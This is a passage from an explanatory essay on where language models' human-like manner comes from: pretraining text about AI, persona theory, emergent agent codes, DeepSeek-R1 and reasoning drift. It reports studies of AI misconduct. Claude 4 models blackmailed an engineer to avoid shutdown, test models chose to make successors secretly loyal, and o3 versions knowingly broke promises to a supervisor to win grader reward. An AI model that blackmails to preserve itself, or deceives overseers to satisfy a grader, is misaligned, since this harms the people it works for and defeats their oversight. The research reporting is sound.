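The axis may partly measure the subject of a conversation rather than who is speaking. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, and any speaker would reply differently to an emotional message than to other messages. The researchers did not test frontier models or models in reasoning mode, so the Assistant in current products may be more stable.

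### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

Experiments that change only the training text are a stronger test of cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

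The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to themselves. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others. This is how often the base models chose the misaligned option:

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
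|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect even on questions without related documents. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to other questions, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many descriptions of AI behaving badly.

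All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Since the post-training was the same, it can't explain this difference.

After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, which is a problem for the simplest version of the persona selection model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but Tice and colleagues found such a lasting effect only in other versions of the experiment,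 where the bad examples came late in training.

Each version was pretrained only once because of the expense, and choosing between two written options is a crude test of behavior. The study also didn't measure whether any of the models spoke of themselves as human. But it shows that text about AI can change how an assistant behaves, which makes it more plausible that text about people does too.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, one of them scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training had linked the persona to the assistant. A model can apparently learn about a character well before it behaves like that character by default.

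### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on Claude. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They think that when the model had to act on its own in a dramatic situation, it fell back on how AI systems behave in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that post-training had improved the Claude character more than others.

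The researchers then trained a base model on fictional stories about AI systems that followed Claude's constitution, and afterward gave it ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved less. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

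Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, even though the scenarios were much like the tests. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset worked just as well, although the assistant in it only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

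The persona selection model offers an explanation for why training on reasons might teach a model more than training on good behavior alone. An assistant that doesn't take a bribe may be honest, or it may not have noticed the bribe, so the example reveals little about its character. An assistant that explains why bribery is wrong is more clearly honest. Direct training could also explain the difference, since a model that learns reasons for acting well can apply them to new cases.

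Many of the stories gave the AI a healthy human psychology. The characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their inner lives. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure these details were necessary and think any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked. But when a developer deliberately writes an inner life into the training text, it becomes hard to separate the two explanations for why a model sounds human. Anthropic has used techniques from this work on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, so emotional language from a newer Claude is weaker evidence that such language arises by default.

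### Where the persona selection model fits badly

Assistants make some mistakes that a person with their knowledge wouldn't make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who wants to write a competent chemist but can't, because the author doesn't know the boiling point of water.

Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, but answered that it was incorrect, then immediately reversed itself and apologized. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as a character who knows arithmetic and as one who treats such questions as tricks. The model may also simply have learned to start answers to this kind of question with "No", which would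 have little to do with character.

These explanations may all be right, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Human-like behavior supports it, and behavior that isn't human-like can be explained as a failure to write a human-like character. The theory is more useful when it predicts a result in advance, as with inoculation prompting.

The evidence from inside the networks may also be skewed. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find the features that support the theory. Post-training does create some new features, including ones for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's emotions. In a study by Minder and colleagues, the new features made up less than 1% of the total, but a small share of features could still have a large effect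 on how an assistant talks about itself.

Lindsey (2026), one of the people who proposed the theory, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is another difficulty for the theory, because if training reliably selected a whole character, an improvement in one context should usually appear in others. The insecure-code experiments show that changes can spread widely, so the theory needs to explain when they will.

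### Is there anything besides the persona?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network could also affect what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask. Researchers call this a "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and the only goals are the character's.

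The "router" view falls between these. In this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice, who knows about the games and lies. Or it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Bob answers honestly, but the system still misleads the user.

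Other views include a human-like agent besides the Assistant. Another character could be playing the Assistant, or the model could be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted. If the model were writing such a story, studying the Assistant's current personality wouldn't reveal how the story would develop.

Post-trained models often behave like plain next-token predictors outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with technical data from a programming notebook, as though the request were part of a file. This is some evidence against the idea that the model has stable goals of its own, since none are visible in that output.

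A coin-flip experiment gave a different result. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if a coin lands heads, and to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result of the flip, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

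The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that Claude likes and dislikes, including versions in which tails led to the preferred task. The tuned model consistently gave a higher probability to the result the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin, which no character in the conversation controls.

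Each view can explain this. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may be writing a story in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Training against harmful content might also have made the model avoid any text that leads toward it. Consistent with that last explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. At the least, these results rule out the idea that a finished assistant still only predicts human text.

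Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from Anthropic or researchers working with it, although Tice and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues are mostly based elsewhere. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. They expect that much longer post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, since reinforcement learning can teach a network to play chess or Go without human examples, and some models seem to learn to seek reward. But their impression is that the theory predicted assistants' behavior as well at the end of 2025 as it had before, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

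## What other training goals and other data produce

Almost every model discussed so far learned from human text, first by prediction and then usually by some kind of reward. This makes it hard to tell whether the human quality comes from the text or from the training goal. Some other kinds of training separate the two:

| Data | Goal | What to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Predict the next token | Text like the source | Base models write roughly as people do |
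| Human text | Predict hidden tokens in any order | Text like the source | Coherent ordinary prose |
| DNA, or strings from a random formula | Predict the next token | More of the same | DNA, or strings much like the formula's |
| No human text | Earn a reward in a game | Any code that works | Codes that work but that people can hardly read |
| Human text, then problems with checkable answers | Predict, then earn a reward | Human wording at first, but no reward for keeping it | Mixed languages and harder-to-follow reasoning in some models |

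Raters' choices are a reward too, but they reflect people's taste. Most of the rewards in this section come from winning a game or getting the right answer, so human taste has much less influence.

### Agents that invent their own code

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a guessing game to test whether rewarding success is enough to produce human-like language. Two programs could succeed only by exchanging symbols that had no meaning at the start. If reward were enough, they should have ended up with something that a person could learn to read.

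The game has 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. A program called A-bot receives an object, such as a green dotted square. A second program, Q-bot, can't see the object but has to name two of its properties, such as its color and shape. Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot replies with one. After a second exchange, Q-bot guesses. Both get a reward of 1 if both properties are right and −10 otherwise. Both start as untrained neural networks and never see any human text.

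The researchers trained the pair on about 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest, under three sets of restrictions:

| Symbols for Q-bot | Symbols for A-bot | A-bot remembers the first round | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored the questions. Its two replies allowed 4,096 combinations, enough to give every object its own, and some objects had several. A red filled triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. This works like a codebook, which has no entries for new objects. The two bots still did better on new objects than random guessing, which would succeed 6.25% of the time.

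The agents didn't use a separate symbol for each property and value, although they had enough to do so, with three symbols for questions and 12 for answers to cover three properties with 12 possible values in total. Q-bot's first symbol indicated which two properties it needed, and its second added nothing. A-bot's second reply had no meaning without its first.

A more language-like code appeared only when the researchers cut A-bot to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Without memory, A-bot couldn't tell the first round from the second, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. Q-bot sent X to ask about color and Y to ask about shape. The reply 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. Anyone with a short dictionary could follow the exchange and work out the right messages for an object that never appeared in training.

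All three codes earned a perfect score in training, so it was the restrictions that favored the readable one, not the reward. The test was small, though, with about 13 new objects and six possible tasks for each, so the three success rates correspond to roughly 20, 30 and 58 right answers out of 78.

### How invented codes differ from human language

Later experiments used photographs, longer messages and more agents. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) reviews many of them. In one game, a sender sees two photographs, perhaps of a dog and a car, and sends a symbol to tell a receiver which one to pick. Agents trained on photographs did nearly as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, so their symbols probably compared simple visual properties, such as which picture was brighter, rather than naming objects such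 as dogs.

One set of agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas in human languages the most common words tend to be short. Long messages are easier to tell apart, and training did not penalize these agents for length, while people need more time and effort to say longer words. Agents can also use different codes for the same meanings depending on their role in the game, as if a person spoke one language when selling and another when buying.

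Some human-like features appear without human data. One pair of agents developed a code in which 5261 meant food, 5261 2250 meant baked food and 5261 2250 5211 meant pizza, moving from general to specific much as a library catalog does. In another game, agents exchanged more messages when the problem was harder. When researchers brought together two groups of agents with different codes, the groups developed a mixed code simpler than either original, as people have done with pidgin languages. People and networks may share these features because they face similar problems.

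*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) compares these results with experiments in which people invent a language. In both cases, codes built from reusable parts are easier to learn. Larger groups of people also develop more systematic languages, but larger groups of agents generally don't unless the researchers make the agents differ from one another. Galke and colleagues suggest that this is because a person can't remember the individual habits of everyone in a large group, while a neural network often can. People also take turns speaking and listening, but the agents did so in only one of the 15 setups the paper lists.

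Later experiments described in the same review complicate Kottur and colleagues' result, because agents handled new inputs well even without a code built from reusable parts. But the review supports the broader point that rewarding communication produces human-like structure only under certain conditions, some of which resemble the limits on human memory and effort. A language model doesn't need these conditions because it can copy the structure from text written by people who were subject to them.

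### Why a reward for right answers leaves the wording free

RLVR also uses a reward that has nothing to do with sounding human, but it starts from a model that has already learned from human text. Given a question x, the model writes out its reasoning, z, and then an answer. A program checks only the answer, so the expected reward is

reward = Σ q(z | x) q(right answer | x, z)

where the sum is over every possible piece of reasoning. The wording of the reasoning matters only through the last factor, the chance that it leads to the right answer.

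In the earlier example of 347 × 28, a model might write, "Thirty times 347 is 10,410, and taking away 694 leaves 9,716." Or it might write "x30 10410 less dbl 9716", or the same steps half in English and half in Chinese. All three get the same reward if they end in 9,716.

This freedom doesn't by itself push the wording away from human language. Under the formula for ideal tuning, two styles that work equally well keep their original ratio, so a model that mostly reasoned in plain English before would continue to do so. But when the KL penalty is as weak as β = 0.001, even a one-point difference in accuracy could determine which style the model uses.

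### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a penalty of this strength to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Every 400 training steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, so the penalty didn't keep R1-Zero close to its original wording.

R1-Zero is a useful test because its developers skipped SFT and preference fine-tuning. They used a short template to instruct a base model to reason before answering, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The model's success rate on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

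However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek points out that the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The mixture therefore came from human data, even though few documents would have switched languages in the middle of an argument. Many bilingual people switch languages when they talk, so the habit is not clearly inhuman.

Training also made some human-sounding phrases more common. Partway through one algebra problem, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek calls this "an anthropomorphic tone". The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. A set of ten such words, including "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common over the run.

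DeepSeek did not reward the model for sounding like a person having an idea. People write "wait" when they notice a mistake, so the base model had probably learned to follow the word with a correction. If corrections led to more right answers, the reward would have made both the corrections and the word "wait" more common. But longer responses may account for part of the increase. Responses grew throughout training, and they became much longer after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

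The evidence from R1-Zero is therefore mixed. Rewarding right answers made the text less readable in some ways but also strengthened a human habit useful for solving problems.

### What keeps the answers readable

DeepSeek wanted a model that people would enjoy using, so it built DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model with more stages of training. Human annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another language model then rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek used these examples for SFT before reinforcement learning.

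Reinforcement learning then included a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, consistency steadily worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left the model's performance in mathematics about the same but made it slightly worse at coding.

For a second round of SFT, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, leaving out those with mixed languages or long paragraphs, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. Finally, it did more reinforcement learning, partly with a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek had trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another AI model had compared. The reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning.

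The scores at each stage show how different the two kinds of reward are. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's final answer to a competitor's, and AIME is the mathematics competition:

| Version | AlpacaEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7% | 77.9% |
| R1 after first SFT | 50.1% | 59.0% |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 74.0% |
| R1 after second SFT | 62.1% | 78.1% |
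| Finished R1 | 87.6% | 79.8% |

The first reinforcement learning stage, which mainly rewarded right answers, raised the mathematics score by 15 points and the AI judge's preference by less than 6. The last stage, which added the helpfulness reward, raised preference by more than 25 points and barely changed the mathematics score. Preference training apparently made the answers much more appealing, although the judge's preference doesn't measure how human they sound.

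DeepSeek also gave R1 some of its human manner on purpose, so the fourth claim in the common explanation is wrong for this model. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 uses "I" more often because DeepSeek thinks users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek warns this may make people trust the model too much, and says R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

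### Measuring language drift

R1-Zero is one model, and "poor readability" is a loose description. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study more generally when a model's reasoning moves away from human language. They define drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, which is large if the model rarely writes things that people often write.

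Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows a model to drift without limit from human reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't. The SFT loss ties the model to its example answers, which limits the drift. For RLVR, they construct a model that gives the least human reasoning possible and then always the right answer, which would earn it the full reward. This shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but they say RLVR need not cause drift in practice.

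They also prove that limiting drift limits how much reward a model can earn. This doesn't show that developers have to choose between readable reasoning and right answers, because a model can have high drift by this definition and still use ordinary language. For example, a model that always answers "Bush" to the 2006 question has infinite drift because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give.

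Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, human reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. If a model wrote the same reasoning and followed it with right answers, the words would have changed meaning. But a mathematician can write a new proof in plain English, and so could a model. That proof would count as drift because people hadn't thought of it, even if they could easily read it.

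Sullivan and Koller trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on grade-school mathematics problems, making five versions of each with SFT on written solutions and five with RLVR. To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points. At each point, they gave three other small models the reasoning so far, without the question, and had them guess the first model's answer. These models should guess the answer sooner if they can follow the reasoning.

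This is only one measure. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers define readability inconsistently, some using human readers and others an AI judge.

The results differed between the models. In this table, a negative number means that RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than SFT reasoning, as measured by the area between the two readability curves:

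| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 63% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In one test problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but gives a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with SFT subtracted $30 and got $70. The RLVR version got the same answer but wrote that the dog cost $100. Each of its sentences is ordinary English, but "the cost of the dog" seems to have come to mean the cost of the grooming.

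Sullivan and Koller think drift happens when a model has to learn something new. The Qwen base model could already solve many of the problems, but it went on to write more questions after answering one, so it mostly had to learn to stop. The Llama and Gemma models rarely got the right answer before training, so they had to find new ways to solve the problems and may have picked up new ways of writing in the process.

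This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only one of the three models showed no drift, and it was the largest and the best at mathematics. The comparison was with SFT rather than the original base models, so part of the gap could come from SFT making the reasoning clearer. Sullivan and Koller also used only one set of problems and no model with more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

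A further test suggests that drift is partly accidental. The researchers had versions of each model read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR versions were worse at reading each other's reasoning than the SFT versions were, even though the RLVR versions had started from the same model and trained on the same problems. If RLVR always led to the same efficient shorthand, the RLVR versions should have done better.

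Much larger models have produced stranger text. A comment on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and suggests that o3 drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. But Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that models did considerably worse when researchers removed the unreadable parts of their reasoning. The strange text may therefore be useful, although removing it could also disrupt the reasoning around it.

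Most other reasoning models write more readably than o3 did, so RLVR evidently doesn't always produce gibberish. Developers may have put more pressure on those models' wording during training or started them from more readable examples.

Drift may also affect the text that users see. Some users complain about "Claudish", their name for the peculiar style of recent Claude models. One online translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Such examples suggest that a helpful model can still write in a way that few people would, though they don't show which training stage is responsible.

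### Siding with the grader

Reward can also change what a model tries to do while leaving its language readable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what it thinks its grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. The study used four versions of o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. None had gone through safety training, so they weren't the o3 that OpenAI released.

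Normally, the grader rewards what developers want, so a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows its developers. To tell these models apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then write code differently, the researchers can tell whose preference matters more.

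Across 14 coding tests, the later versions of the model sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others instead, the results changed much less over the training run. This suggests that training made the model give more weight to the grader in particular, rather than making it more responsive to documents in general.

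A test of honesty gave the clearest result. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference, according to the documents. Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. In one example, the model from late in training considered what the grader would mark as a pass, planned to make the promise and break it, wrote "This is explicit deception," and then carried out the plan. The researchers chose this example because it was striking,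 but it shows that a model can pursue the grader's approval while reasoning in plain English.

The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. It also comes from a single training run. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the results. They also tried the method on models trained to cheat on tests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

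How human a grader-following model sounds would depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. It might be warm and chatty where it predicts a reward for this, and terse elsewhere. Human text contains many examples of people trying to please examiners, but pretraining on that text can't alone explain why the behavior became stronger during reinforcement learning.

### Predicting DNA

Prediction without human text is easier to assess. A DNA sequence is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, so a developer can train a model on it with the same loss as for English. To lower the loss, the model has to learn which letters tend to follow which sequences. The Arc Institute's Evo models learned this from genomes, and they generate DNA sequences.

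This confirms that nothing in the next-token goal refers to humans. So do the results of Skobelev and colleagues, who trained small models on an artificial language generated by a random formula. The models' output was no more humanlike than that language.

### Predicting text in any order

A diffusion language model learns from human text but doesn't predict it from left to right. In the most common kind, training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on either side. To write new text, the model starts with all the tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps.

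In theory, this can match the source as well as next-token prediction does, because the probability of a text is the same whatever order the model predicts its tokens in. Suppose half the replies to a question are "George Bush" and half are "Bill Clinton", and each first name and surname is one token. A model could fill in the surname first, choosing "Bush" half the time and "Clinton" half the time, and then always add the matching first name. Both replies would then appear as often as they do in the source.

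Filling in several tokens at once is faster, but it can produce combinations that never occur in the source. If half the replies in the source are "George Bush" and half are "Bill Clinton", a model that fills in both names at once chooses each independently, so a quarter of its replies will be "George Clinton" and another quarter "Bill Bush". With more steps, the model makes fewer of these mistakes. So a diffusion model may write less like its source because of how it generates text, even if it has learned the right probabilities.

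LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that researchers in China released in 2025, writes coherent prose and can hold a conversation after supervised fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to produce human-sounding text without next-token prediction. But LLaDA still learned by predicting human text, only in a different order. To find out whether diffusion or next-token prediction produces more human-sounding text, researchers would need to train models of the same size on the same text and compare them at several numbers of generation steps.

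### Why it is hard to separate the data from the goal

These results suggest that the data matter more than the prediction goal. Next-token prediction produces humanlike text only when the model is trained on human text, and predicting tokens in a different order can produce humanlike text too. The effects of rewards vary. R1-Zero's reward made "wait" more common but let the model mix languages, while HAL's reward made models seem more human because its preferred answers seemed more human. Training on prediction can also make a model more humanlike after pretraining, as it did when Centaur learned from participants' choices.

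Most of the comparisons change several things at once, though. Kottur and colleagues' agents lacked human text, but they were also tiny, used an older network design and played only a simple game. Two agents that need to identify a color and a shape have little use for grammar. Larger agents that had to negotiate, explain and remember might invent something much closer to a human language. The DNA models differ from chatbots in subject as well as data, since there is no human way of writing a genome to compare their output with.

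A cleaner experiment would train one large network on the same mathematics problems with and without pretraining on human text. But reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. For each question, DeepSeek's method generates 16 responses and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero began with a success rate of 15.6% on the competition problems. At that rate, at least one response in 16 would be right 93% of the time. At a success rate of one in a million, a group of 16 would include a right answer for only about one question in 60,000. An untrained network that writes random tokens would do far worse. Games such as chess and Go avoid this problem because two players making random moves will sometimes produce a winner, but random tokens almost never solve an algebra problem.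 In RLVR, the model's first successful attempts therefore come from human text, as does its style, and researchers can't remove the style without also losing those attempts.
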